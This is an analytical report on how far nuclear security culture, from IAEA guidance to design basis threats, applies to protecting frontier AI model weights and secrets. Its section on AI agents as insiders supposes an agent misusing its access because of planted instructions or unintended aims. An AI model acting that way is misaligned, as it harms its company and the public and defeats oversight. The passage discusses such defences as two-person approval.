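# Limits of applying nuclear security culture to commercial AI companies

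## What nuclear security culture is and why AI companies are compared with it

Nuclear security culture is the part of an organization's culture that affects how well it protects nuclear material and plants from theft and sabotage. It matters because fences, cameras and locks protect a site only if the people who work there use them properly, maintain them and speak up when something looks wrong. The standard account is *Nuclear Security Culture* (2008), a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that advises states on the peaceful use of nuclear technology.

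Policy writers, researchers and at least one former OpenAI employee now hold up the nuclear industry as an example for frontier AI companies, the firms that train models among the most capable of their time. Like nuclear operators, these firms hold something that a thief could use to do great harm. The example is difficult to apply because an AI company guards a computer file, its researchers publish and change employers, and it competes on speed without a regulator like those that oversee the nuclear industry.

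### The IAEA's model

The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Culture* defines the term as an "assembly of characteristics, attitudes and behaviour" of individuals, organizations and institutions that serves to support and enhance nuclear security. The definition covers ministries and regulators as well as site guards.

To structure its definition, the IAEA adapted the management scholar Edgar Schein's model of organizational culture, in which an observer can see some layers directly and has to infer others. The bottom layer consists of two beliefs, that a credible threat exists and that nuclear security is important. The threat includes insiders, who could misuse their authorized access knowingly or under pressure. The IAEA holds that without these beliefs an effective culture will not exist, however good the equipment.

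The beliefs support five principles that managers are supposed to instil: motivation, leadership, commitment and responsibility, professionalism and competence, and learning and improvement. The next layer consists of sixteen management systems that turn these principles into routine, ranging from a visible security policy and staff training to trustworthiness checks, emergency drills and dealings with the regulator. Behaviour is the layer that anyone can observe. It includes how leaders use their authority, whether they invite dissent before a decision, and whether staff follow procedures, cooperate and stay vigilant.

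In the model, beliefs shape behaviour, people imitate the behaviour they see around them, and what top managers do or fail to do has the most influence. An outsider has to infer beliefs from behaviour, and that inference is weaker because a worker may follow every rule for fear of punishment while thinking the threat is imaginary.

The IAEA attaches indicators to these headings. One calls for compensating measures whenever security equipment is out of service. For example, if a camera covering a stretch of a reactor's fence fails on a Friday evening, the shift supervisor posts a guard there until the camera is repaired. Another indicator is that top managers visit staffed security posts, with special attention to back shifts and weekends. A site director might visit the gatehouse at three on a Sunday morning, when the guards have the least to do and don't expect a visit.

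A third concerns vigilance: staff notice unusual occurrences, question them and report them quickly. A technician who finds a broken seal on a cabinet tells a supervisor before carrying on with the job, even if a careless colleague probably broke it. The IAEA wants managers to ask what went wrong rather than who was at fault, and to reduce the penalty for people who report their own violations, because harsh penalties would discourage others from reporting.

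The World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS) publishes good practice for the industry. Its 2016 guide, *Nuclear Security Culture*, says that workers in a weak culture may resent security features, work around them and hesitate to mention a colleague's odd behaviour. WINS also quotes Eugene Habiger, a former commander of US strategic nuclear forces, who described good security as "20% equipment and 80% culture". WINS offers no measurement to support this slogan, but it conveys how much weight practitioners give to people's attitudes and behaviour.

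### A principle inside a legal system

Culture entered the formal rules of nuclear security quite late. In June 2000, members of an expert group considering whether states should revise the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, the main treaty on the subject, suggested extracting a short set of objectives and principles from the IAEA's existing recommendations. Security culture became Fundamental Principle F, one of twelve, and the IAEA's Board of Governors endorsed the set in September 2001. The treaty's parties agreed by consensus in July 2005 on an amendment containing the principles, but it took effect only in May 2016, according to the IAEA's *Enhancing Nuclear Security Culture in Organizations* (2021).

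Under the principle, which is one sentence long, organizations that carry out physical protection should give "due priority" to developing and maintaining a security culture. It includes no measure, amount of money or test, so an inspector could do little with it alone. The 2008 guide supplied the missing content, and the 2021 guidance added practical advice on training, action plans and codes of conduct.

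None of this guidance binds states. The IAEA treats nuclear security as a national responsibility, and it writes guidance, offers review missions and helps governments that ask. The state licenses operators, decides who may enter a site or see sensitive information, criminalizes theft and sabotage, and specifies the threat that operators must plan for (the design basis threat). The operator is primarily responsible for carrying out the protective measures. A regulator oversees the operator, and the state's rules provide for enforcement when an operator breaks them or fails a performance test.

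National regulators can give the IAEA's advice more force, as Hungary's has done. The Hungarian Atomic Energy Authority (HAEA) uses the IAEA's layers as headings in its guideline *Security culture*, which explains to operators how to comply with a government decree. WINS wants regulators to go further and require each site director to create and sign a programme for assessing and strengthening culture, and to report on it regularly.

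The IAEA admits that a culture is hard to impose or cultivate, and recommends role models, training and positive reinforcement. Yet it also calls comprehensive regulation "inextricably linked" with an effective security culture. An AI company that adopted the working habits of nuclear security on its own initiative would be doing the operator's part without the regulation that the state provides.

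### Security culture and safety culture

Safety culture is the corresponding idea for accidents, where nobody intends the harm. The IAEA defines it in very similar terms, as the characteristics and attitudes which ensure that safety issues receive the attention their significance warrants. Both cultures involve a questioning attitude, rigour, prudence and good communication, and many people belong to both. But security culture must also account for an adversary who studies the defences and adapts to them.

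Safety culture pushes everyone to share information openly, while security culture restricts it to authorized people with a need to know, because an adversary could use it. If engineers at one plant discover a valve that can stick open, every plant with that valve should hear about it, and publishing the problem widely does no harm. If they discover that a visitor can defeat a gate alarm with a magnet, every plant with that alarm should hear about it too, but a public notice would also show burglars how to defeat it.

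The IAEA leaves the conflict to managers' judgment rather than a fixed rule. It asks that senior managers have the authority to settle clashes between safety, security and operations by weighing the overall risk. WINS proposes a partial solution, a database of security incidents and their root causes that nuclear organizations would share among themselves, perhaps modeled on the system that the US industry body INPO runs for nuclear safety. This would preserve some of the learning without publishing the weak points. But it depends on the organizations trusting one another with such information, and direct commercial rivals may not.

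### What an AI company has to lose

Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are an AI company's closest equivalent to nuclear material. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, so a thief could save years of work and wipe out a rival's lead.

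The theft of model weights could do more than financial harm. Many of the safeguards that stop a model from helping with a weapon, for example, are in the weights themselves, and *AI Security Priorities* warns that a thief could remove them and redistribute the unrestricted model at scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that a thief would lack the restraints that reputation, customers and legal duties place on a legitimate developer. The same report identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so the argument is based on a foreseen danger rather than past losses.

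Confidence in the present defences is low. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 on the research institute RAND's five-level scale (cited in Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Level 3 should keep out criminals but not skilled hackers working for a government. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic had said in its own August risk report that its safeguards do not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers using novel methods (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

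### Why people reach for the nuclear example

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compares the leakage of model weights and research ideas to the leakage of nuclear weapon designs, and notes that nobody can recall weights once they are public. It describes protecting weights as both a social and a technical problem, because some employees might release a model out of a belief in unrestricted access to technology. A firewall is of limited use against a person whose job requires access. Nuclear operators have spent two decades on formal guidance about such insiders, which is probably the best reason for an AI company to look at what they do.

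Other proposals draw on different parts of nuclear practice. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have federal agencies set hazard levels for AI, modelled partly on the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories, and would put independent examiners inside the companies. David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, wants AI labs to operate like aviation or the nuclear industry, with layers of redundant safeguards, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. He worries that ordinary human error will let a dangerous system get out of control. This is an argument for safety culture, but it does not show that the same measures would stop a spy.

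Critics think the comparison has already gone too far. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI, as a general-purpose technology, is so different from nuclear technology that policy built on the analogy is flawed from the start. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, objects that likening AI to nuclear weapons has won out over some fifty rival analogies, but grants that it usefully draws attention to the danger of leaving enormous decisions to single individuals. Both objections are about weapons and treaties, so they do not automatically apply to smaller matters of security culture, such as how a shift supervisor should treat a broken camera.

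### Three senses of borrowing

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) is the most systematic review of such comparisons. Hatz searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the open web by keyword, followed up reference lists, and kept English-language works that focus on AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. Hatz excluded works that made no recommendation for AI or barely engaged with a nuclear case or theory. The remaining 43 studies fall into four groups: the early history of the technology, international strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation.

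Their authors list many differences. AI is intangible software where nuclear technology is physical, it advances faster, and private firms dominate it where states controlled nuclear technology from early on. Outsiders find it harder to monitor, and no event has produced agreement about its risks comparable to the reaction to Hiroshima. Hatz nonetheless finds that the comparison does useful work that does not depend on close similarity:

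- It supplies concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues reworked nuclear deterrence into a theory of how rival states might hold each other's AI projects at risk of sabotage.
- It supplies warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a US proposal for international control of atomic energy, as a device for cementing American dominance, and one study in the review infers that AI agreements which lock in one country's lead will look unfair to its rivals.
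- It widens the range of options. Statesmen once seriously discussed an international monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities, which makes it easier to discuss something as drastic for AI.

The finding deserves somewhat less weight because Hatz left out works without recommendations, and so selected authors who already saw nuclear history as a basis for recommendations. A review of how scholars use an analogy also cannot show that the resulting policies would succeed. But a warning can be sound precisely where two fields differ, so the main point still holds.

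"Learning from the nuclear industry" may therefore mean at least three things, and an objection to one may not apply to the others. One is copying an institution, which means creating for AI a body or legal arrangement that the nuclear world already has, such as a licensing regulator or resident examiners. This takes legislation, and the differences on Hatz's list matter most here, since an inspectorate built around physical material has no obvious way to count copies of a file.

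An AI company can copy a working practice without waiting for a statute. For example, it could adopt the reactor's rule about the broken camera: if the software that records access to its model weights fails, nobody may access the weights until another check is in place. The rule might not hold up as well at an AI company, because staff would be under pressure to meet a release date, whereas the reactor's staff work under a regulator's supervision.

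Borrowing only a question from nuclear security culture is more modest still. The IAEA would have a plant manager ask whether staff really believe that a colleague could steal nuclear material. A security manager at an AI company might ask whether researchers believe the same about model weights, and then arrive at a remedy that no nuclear plant has used. The differences between software and uranium are little reason not to ask, but asking improves security only if somebody acts on the answer.

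No published study appears to apply the IAEA's security culture guide to AI companies, although security culture seems a natural practice to copy. The nearest group in Hatz's review, on domestic regulation, recommends a strong safety culture, which is concerned with preventing accidents rather than theft. A RAND study comes closer, drawing lessons for frontier AI security from seven US compliance regimes, including the nuclear one, and from interviews with government, industry and cybersecurity experts. However, it focuses more on the rules organizations must satisfy than on the habits of the people inside them. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025) draws on consultations between nuclear security and AI specialists, but it examines the danger that frontier AI poses to nuclear sites. Because there is little direct literature, most of the arguments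 on either side come from wider debates about AI security and nuclear analogies.

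## Protecting something that can be copied, published or remembered

Most nuclear security rules concern physical material kept in a known place. AI is intangible software, as the studies in Hatz's review point out, so anyone with access to a file can copy it.

### The argument from copying

The case against guarding model weights as if they were plutonium goes like this:

1. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so a stocktake shows no loss.
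2. Whoever holds the copy can duplicate it again at almost no cost.
3. The owner cannot reliably recover every copy.
4. An AI company therefore has to prevent the first unauthorized copy, because it may never notice the theft and could not reverse it.

In material accounting, nuclear operators compare the amount of material in their records with the amount they measure. Suppose a plant's records show 100 kg of plutonium and a thief takes 2 kg. The next measurement finds 98 kg, so the operator learns of a problem even if every guard and camera missed the thief. If someone copies a 2-terabyte model, the company still has all 2 terabytes, so the same kind of check would not reveal the theft.

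Someone who steals 2 kg of plutonium can't turn it into 4 kg, and no longer has it after selling it. A thief can copy stolen model weights and sell them repeatedly while keeping them. If the police recover the 2 kg of plutonium, the danger from that theft is over, but if they seize a hard disk containing stolen weights, they still don't know how many other copies exist.

Copying something leaves the original in place, so a defendant can argue that the owner lost nothing. After a jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding of stealing trade secrets, his lawyers asked for three months of home confinement, arguing in part that Google had suffered no actual loss, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026).

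This contrast is slightly overstated, because measurement errors can hide the theft of nuclear material. If a plant can measure its plutonium only to within 1 kg, and resets its books to the measured figure after each stocktake, a thief can take half a kilogram between stocktakes and stay within the error each time. After four rounds the thief has 2 kg. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999), which investigated the US nuclear weapons laboratories, reported that the gap between recorded and measured material had reached 6,174 pounds (2.8 tonnes) over fifty years. Officials had attributed an earlier gap to measurement error and to residue in machinery, wiping cloths and scrap, an explanation that may well have been right but that stocktaking could not prove.

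An AI company cannot detect the theft of its weights through a stocktake, because copying leaves the original in place. It can still log each access to the weights and monitor the traffic leaving its data centres, but these methods only work if they record the copying as it happens. A stocktake of nuclear material can reveal a theft months later, without any record of how the thief did it. A gap in the logs is therefore more serious for an AI company than a broken camera is for a nuclear plant that measures its material well.

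### Why the size of the weights helps

Model weights are large files, so a defender can slow their theft by limiting outgoing bandwidth. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025), the policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that companies can protect their most important weights even against skilled state attackers. He takes a trillion parameters as a conservative size for a frontier model. At two bytes per parameter, that is 2 terabytes. Sending the file takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 185 days at 1 megabit per second.

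A limit on outgoing data can therefore serve part of the purpose of a guarded gate, by slowing a thief down until somebody notices. It need not disrupt work much, because hardly anyone, even among a company's own researchers, needs the weights themselves. They need the model's answers, and text takes up little data. At six bytes a word, a 1-megabit link carries about 20,000 words a second, enough for about two thousand people reading ten words a second.

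If a company's model wrote a thousand words a day for each of a billion users, it would send out 6 terabytes of text a day, three times the size of the weights, so a single cap on all the company's outgoing traffic would be useless. The company would instead have to cap individual links and accounts, and check that the data looks like answers rather than pieces of a file. Brundage proposes a similar system, in which equipment at both ends of every cable would pass only approved kinds of data, up to a daily volume, and anything unusual would trigger a review.

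A thief could also shrink the file by storing each parameter less precisely. At half a byte per parameter, sending it over the slow link would take 46 days rather than 185. A 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, so the data centre still needs guards. Brundage wants several people to approve any transfer of the weights and to watch anyone who goes near the chips. Both rules would be familiar at a nuclear site.

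Much of this was still a plan when Brundage wrote. Confidential computing, which uses hardware features to shield data even while a chip is using it, did not yet work for production-size models, and nobody had tested it enough against serious attackers. Brundage claims only that weight security looks achievable with shared investment, not that any company has achieved it.

### Secrets small enough to remember

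Limits on outgoing data don't protect a secret that fits in a sentence, and many algorithmic secrets (unpublished ideas about how to train or run models better) are about that short. Brundage suspects that protecting a large share of them would cost too much, since a researcher can remember one and pass it on in conversation. The table shows how quickly other kinds of information could leave, assuming six bytes per word and 500 words per page.

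| What leaves | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at two bytes per parameter | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 185 days |
| Weights at half a byte per parameter | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 46 days |
| A million answers of 1,000 words | 6 gigabytes | 48 seconds | 13 hours |
| 2,000 pages of plain text | 6 megabytes | 0.05 seconds | 48 seconds |

Brundage thinks companies can tolerate losing many of these ideas. An idea is valuable only to someone with the hardware to use it, and hardware is easier to govern. A rival that learns a better training method still has to pay for the training. This is reassuring if a criminal gang gets the idea, but less so if it reaches a large company or a major state that already owns the data centres and may lack only the idea.

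Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, bypasses the security around the weights because the attacker never needs access to them. The attacker may look like an ordinary customer. A million long answers might make a useful training set, and they total 0.3% of the size of the weights. Brundage concedes that a company can hardly defend against this without making its product less useful. Nuclear plants don't have this problem, because the electricity they sell can't be used to copy the reactor.

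The better a distilled model imitates the original, the weaker the case for guarding the original's weights. In early 2025 some people suspected that the Chinese company DeepSeek had partly distilled its R1 model from OpenAI's o1. Brundage had seen no conclusive proof, and noted that R1 was weaker than OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks. The White House has since accused China of industrial-scale distillation and promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. The accusation does not establish how close the copies come to the originals. As long as the copies are weaker, a thief still has a reason to want the weights.

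Some developers publish their weights, as DeepSeek did with R1, and Brundage welcomes the benefits of some open models. Guarding a closed model then protects only the capabilities that the best open model lacks, and only until open models catch up. Brundage estimated that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. Even that may be enough time to fix a vulnerability that a more capable model could exploit.

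Open release of model weights also makes a nuclear-style security culture harder to teach. The IAEA's model of security culture starts from a belief that the threat is real. Nuclear plant workers never see another firm give plutonium away, but AI researchers can download a competitor's weights and may reasonably wonder why their own employer's weights need protection.

### Nuclear secrets leaked too

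The copying argument also applies to much of nuclear history. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, worked at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946 and gave the Soviet Union detailed documents on the design of the implosion bomb. Checking the plutonium inventory could not have exposed him. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist at a Dutch engineering firm, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

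In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the philosopher Toby Ord cites a Soviet estimate that spies supplied about 10,000 typewritten pages on the bomb, and a common estimate that their spying saved the Soviet programme one to two years. Ord infers that even an AI project as secure as Los Alamos would lose its key ideas within roughly two months to two years of each breakthrough, and that a commercial setting might be worse. This estimate is a guess based on one wartime case. Ord grants that only the Soviet Union spied so successfully, and that it could recruit from communist societies abroad. But he suggests that a belief in open technology might similarly motivate people to leak.

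Secrecy by agreement among scientists was fragile. Before the war, the physicist Leo Szilárd persuaded several colleagues to withhold sensitive results, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris declined to suppress a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. That publication set off several national weapons programmes, according to a study by Katja Grace, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute summarized in *New report* (2015). Grace concludes that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project, but may have mattered little because the project was far behind for other reasons. Joliot-Curie's refusal alone was enough to end most of the secrecy effort, which is an awkward precedent for AI companies.

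Secrecy can also reveal information. Ord recounts that Soviet scientists guessed the US was building a bomb when the names of prominent physicists disappeared from the journals. Three days after bombing Nagasaki in August 1945, the US published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project. It later removed a sentence about a problem in reactors from the second edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and learned that the problem was important. In *International control of powerful technology*, a study of the failed Baruch Plan, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) expect secrecy to play an important "and perhaps harmful" role in attempts to control other powerful technologies. An AI company that keeps its methods secret to prevent theft also hides them from outsiders who might check its claims.

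In an account by Los Alamos National Laboratory, the historian Alex Wellerstein notes that the Americans who drafted the forerunner of the Baruch Plan in 1946 focused on uranium because Robert Oppenheimer believed that international control needed a basis other than secrecy. Nobody can make a bomb without uranium, however much they know. Nuclear security could tolerate some leaks of knowledge because it also controlled a scarce material. The closest equivalent in AI is computing hardware, but a thief who has a model's weights can skip the training and needs only enough hardware to run the model.

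### Scientists who resisted the rules

A frontier AI company is more like a weapons laboratory than a power station, because its most valuable staff are researchers. The American weapons laboratories had guards, security clearances and secrecy laws, and still struggled to get scientists to take security seriously. In 1999 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board interviewed more than 100 witnesses and visited five of the Energy Department's weapons sites. It found "a deeply rooted culture of low regard for" security and, at times, hostility to it.

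The physical defences were mostly impressive, and Los Alamos owned more than four weapons for each armed officer. But the laboratories' checks on visitors were so weak that a foreign agent had little need to break in, and could probably apply for a pass, walk in and start a conversation. Some employees held clearances only so that they could take a shorter route from the car park. Officials at one site at first refused to fix a weakness because nobody had estimated how likely a loss was. The department had nine secretaries in 22 years, and managers outlasted reformers by waiting for the next change of leadership.

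The board admitted that it could not establish how much damage spies had done, and its inquiry lasted only 90 days. The inquiry also came two years before the IAEA endorsed security culture as a principle, so it doesn't test the later guidance. Its findings do undermine the idea that AI researchers are uniquely unsuited to security, because nuclear physicists also disliked rules from administrators who didn't understand their work, and the board still believed that security could coexist with great science. It thought the attitudes of laboratory staff would protect secrets better than any law or management chart. That supports working on culture, though the laboratories had twenty years of warnings and changed little.

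### Publishing, changing jobs and vetting

AI companies now publish less than academic norms would suggest. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 without disclosing its size or training method, and two years later Brundage still had to rely on public speculation about the number of parameters. Yet a product reveals information even when its maker publishes little. OpenAI demonstrated a model that used reinforcement learning to reason at greater length, and a few months later DeepSeek published a paper describing a similar approach. Whether or not DeepSeek took anything from OpenAI, it knew that the goal was achievable. Similarly, Ord considers the feasibility of an atomic bomb one of the most important secrets of the 1940s, and the bombing of Hiroshima revealed it.

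Unlike plutonium, which stays at the plant when an engineer leaves, some of an AI company's secrets leave in its employees' memories. Brundage writes that employees move between AI companies "all the time, bringing secrets with them", but gives no figures. California, where several of the leading companies have their headquarters, voids nearly all contract clauses that would stop an employee from joining a competitor. A company can still sue over stolen trade secrets, but it can't keep a researcher from working for a rival, where they may bring up a half-remembered idea in their first meeting.

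The Manhattan Project faced a similar problem because many of its scientists would leave after the war. Its director, General Leslie Groves, commissioned the Smyth Report partly to draw a clear line between what they could discuss and what they could be prosecuted for revealing. An AI company could do the same by telling departing staff which few ideas it considers secret, rather than claiming that everything is. It could enforce that secrecy only through a civil suit or a trade-secrets prosecution, without the wartime secrecy regime that Groves had.

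The Ding case suggests how strong that backing is. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*. In those months Ding also discussed a senior job at one Chinese start-up and began founding another. A jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026. In August the judge upheld the seven counts of trade-secret theft but threw out the seven counts of economic espionage, because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

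Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and in October the US imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to the case (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet the uploads went on for nearly a year. Google detected and reported the theft but could not undo it. A limit designed to protect weights would not have helped, because two thousand pages of plain text would pass through even the slow link in under a minute. In one respect the case supports following the nuclear example, since trustworthiness checks and watchful colleagues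 are supposed to catch an employee who moves files to a private account while negotiating with another firm.

The most thorough nuclear-style check would be a government security clearance for everyone at a frontier AI company. Brundage considers this unworkable because the US normally reserves clearances for citizens, and many non-citizens are critical to the companies. Excluding them could destroy the technical lead that the clearances were meant to protect. The atomic bomb depended on immigrants such as Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, and the 1999 board called some later foreign researchers nearly irreplaceable.

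Security clearances also work badly when large numbers of people are involved. In the late 1980s the Energy Department had a backlog of more than 120,000 personnel investigations, and a few years later inspectors found that one laboratory had cleared over 2,000 employees who did not need classified information. Few people need direct access to model weights, so an AI company could closely vet only those people, but this would do little to protect the ideas its other researchers remember.

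### AI agents as insiders

Unlike plutonium, an AI model can be given access to its company's computer systems. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, can have permission to read code, run experiments and move files. This makes it an insider, and it could misuse its access because an outsider has planted instructions in a document it reads, or because training has left it with aims its developers did not intend. Background checks and prison sentences do not obviously apply to an agent. Limits on access and rules requiring a second approval still apply, but the second approval should not come from another copy of the same model, which may have the same fault.

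## Commercial competition without a nuclear-style regulator or an agreed threat

If someone stole plutonium or a frontier model's weights, most of the harm could fall on people outside the organization that lost them. A nuclear operator has to pay for protection to keep its licence, but an AI company largely decides for itself how much to buy, and a rival may overtake it while it spends time on security.

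### Why a company may buy too little security

Suppose better security would cost an AI company $200 million a year, mostly through slower research, and would cut the yearly chance of losing its best model from 10% to 2%. Suppose also a theft would cost the company $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion. The security would reduce the company's expected loss by only $80 million a year, so the company has no financial reason to buy it. But it would reduce the total expected loss, including everyone else's, by $800 million a year, four times what the security costs.

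A delay for security hurts a company more when a rival is only a few months behind. If every company accepted the same delay, none would fall behind the others, but none can count on the rest to accept it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025), a RAND study of US compliance regimes, argues that companies may hold back on security if they believe their peers are doing so. Google DeepMind warns in its safety framework that its protections may reduce the risk to society only if other developers protect their models similarly. Otherwise, a thief who finds one company well defended could try to steal a model nearly as good from another.

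AI companies can reasonably argue that security should be left to them. They already want to protect expensive intellectual property, they have money and technical talent, and several have published security commitments. This argument is most convincing when the thief is a competitor who would take the company's customers. Commercial incentives are probably weakest against the most capable attackers, because a foreign intelligence service that used a stolen model quietly might cost the company very little.

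### Lessons from other regulated industries

Mitch and colleagues examined how such regimes have changed these incentives elsewhere. Besides nuclear power, their seven case studies (their table lists eight) cover industries such as chemicals, electricity, health care and payment cards. Relatively few of the 17 people they interviewed in early 2025 worked at AI companies at the time. They conclude that a working regime needs four elements:

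- A capable overseer, with legal authority, staff and expertise. The office that enforces US health-privacy rules lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and breaches rose.
- Clear security requirements. Detailed rules are easier to enforce but can encourage box-ticking. Looser rules suit varied sites, but somebody competent has to judge each company's plan.
- Independent verification. The Defense Department used to let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity, until audits in 2019 found that some lacked multifactor authentication.
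- Enforcement, through fines, bad publicity or the loss of a contract or licence.

A regulatory regime that starts well can also decay. The Department of Homeland Security issued cybersecurity guidance for high-risk chemical plants in 2009. Government auditors found in 2020 that the department had not revised it in more than a decade and that some plants no longer considered it relevant. The law behind the programme expired in 2023, so the government can't enforce even the old rules.

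AI rules could become outdated much faster than nuclear rules. Mitch and colleagues outline a regime whose strictest tier covers models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. If developers learn to build a model as dangerous as one at that threshold with a tenth of the computing power, it will fall into a lower tier unless someone lowers the threshold.

That regime is the first of their four options for AI. The table gives their ratings.

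| Option | Who has to comply | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | All developers of high-risk models | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers that supply federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Developers that join | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
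| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | Low | Light |

These ratings are informed judgments. Mitch and colleagues found too little public data on security performance to say which kind of regime protects best. Their reasoning is still plausible, since members will leave a voluntary scheme if its requirements are too strict.

Under the first option, fines for critical violations would start at $10 million and might grow by $5 million a day until the company fixed the problem. In the earlier example, better security would cost the company $120 million more than the company would gain from it, and the fine would reach that amount after 22 days. But the proposal caps total fines at a share of annual revenue, perhaps 2%, so a company with revenue below $6 billion could still find it cheaper to pay the fine than to buy better security. The regulator could also suspend training,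 which would probably worry a company racing its competitors more than a fine would.

### How a nuclear operator learns whom to defend against

A regulator can't enforce "adequate" security until somebody decides which attackers it must stop. Nuclear regulation settles this with the design basis threat, usually in five steps:

1. The state's intelligence and police agencies assess who might attack a nuclear site and what those attackers could do.
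2. The regulator or another state authority decides which of them an operator must be able to stop, and describes their numbers, weapons, skills, tactics and possible inside help.
3. The operator designs its guards, barriers, alarms and computer security against that description, and the regulator reviews the plan.
4. Inspectors check the site and test its defences.
5. The state takes the main responsibility for attackers beyond the description.

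In the US, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes an outline of the threat that nuclear power plants must defend against, but keeps details such as the number of attackers secret. The attackers in the outline are well trained and willing to kill or die. They may have automatic weapons, explosives, vehicle bombs and an insider's help, and they may attack computers. Under a 2005 law, the NRC must stage mock attacks at each plant at least once every three years. A trained team tries to reach equipment whose loss could damage the reactor, and the plant's guards try to stop it.

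Managers at a nuclear plant can also use the description of the attackers they must defend against to settle disagreements about security. If a security manager asks for ten more guards and the finance director objects, they can work out whether the plant could defeat those attackers without the extra guards. At an AI company, the two would first have to agree on whether to plan for an amateur hacker or a foreign intelligence service.

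### Enemy states and the limit of the operator's duty

The NRC's threat description has an upper limit. The NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), usually cited as 10 CFR 50.13, exempts applicants for a reactor licence from providing design features or other measures specifically against attacks by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". A later NRC section, *Attacks and destructive acts*, extends the exemption to standard reactor designs and early site permits. The 1967 section was still in force in July 2026, according to *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.

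Reactor builders were exempted from protecting their plants against foreign attack on the reasoning that national defence is the government's job. In 1968 a federal appeals court upheld the exemption when a Florida resident sought to make the builder of two reactors protect them against an attack from Cuba. Power companies don't have military equipment such as fighter jets, and the public would probably not want them to.

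US nuclear regulation largely does not require private reactor operators to defend against a hostile state, the attacker that AI companies fear most. People who want AI companies to withstand the best foreign intelligence services "like a nuclear plant" are therefore asking them to do more than a plant operator has to do alone.

The parallel is limited because the exemption concerns attacks and sabotage, while an AI company worries mainly about covert theft. A reactor operator must also guard against insiders and hackers up to the design basis threat, and often can't tell who is paying them. A two-person rule works the same way whether the dishonest employee sells to a criminal or a foreign government.

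Dividing security work between the government and the company would also be harder in AI. An air force can intercept a bomber before it reaches a reactor, but a foreign hacker comes through the AI company's own network, where the government has no border at which to stop the attack. The government could still help with intelligence, vetting and testing, as it already does for the contractors who run its nuclear weapons laboratories and must protect secrets from foreign spies.

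### RAND's substitute for a design basis threat

The nearest AI equivalent is *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the research institute RAND. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six national security officials, and lists 38 ways to steal model weights. The methods range from guessing passwords to bribing staff to a military takeover. One requires only a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

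The experts then rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for each of five classes of attacker. A defence is first required at the lowest security level whose attackers have a realistic chance of using the method it blocks. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 most professional hackers who are not making a special effort. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. Level 4 covers most standard operations by leading state hackers, and level 5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

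Like a design basis threat, the scale starts from the attacker and works back to the defence. It is more open, because anyone can read and criticize it. But the experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers. Many of the national security experts said the vast majority of top state operations they knew of had never become public, so RAND warns that its estimates may be too low. A government writing a design basis threat can draw on secret intelligence about those operations.

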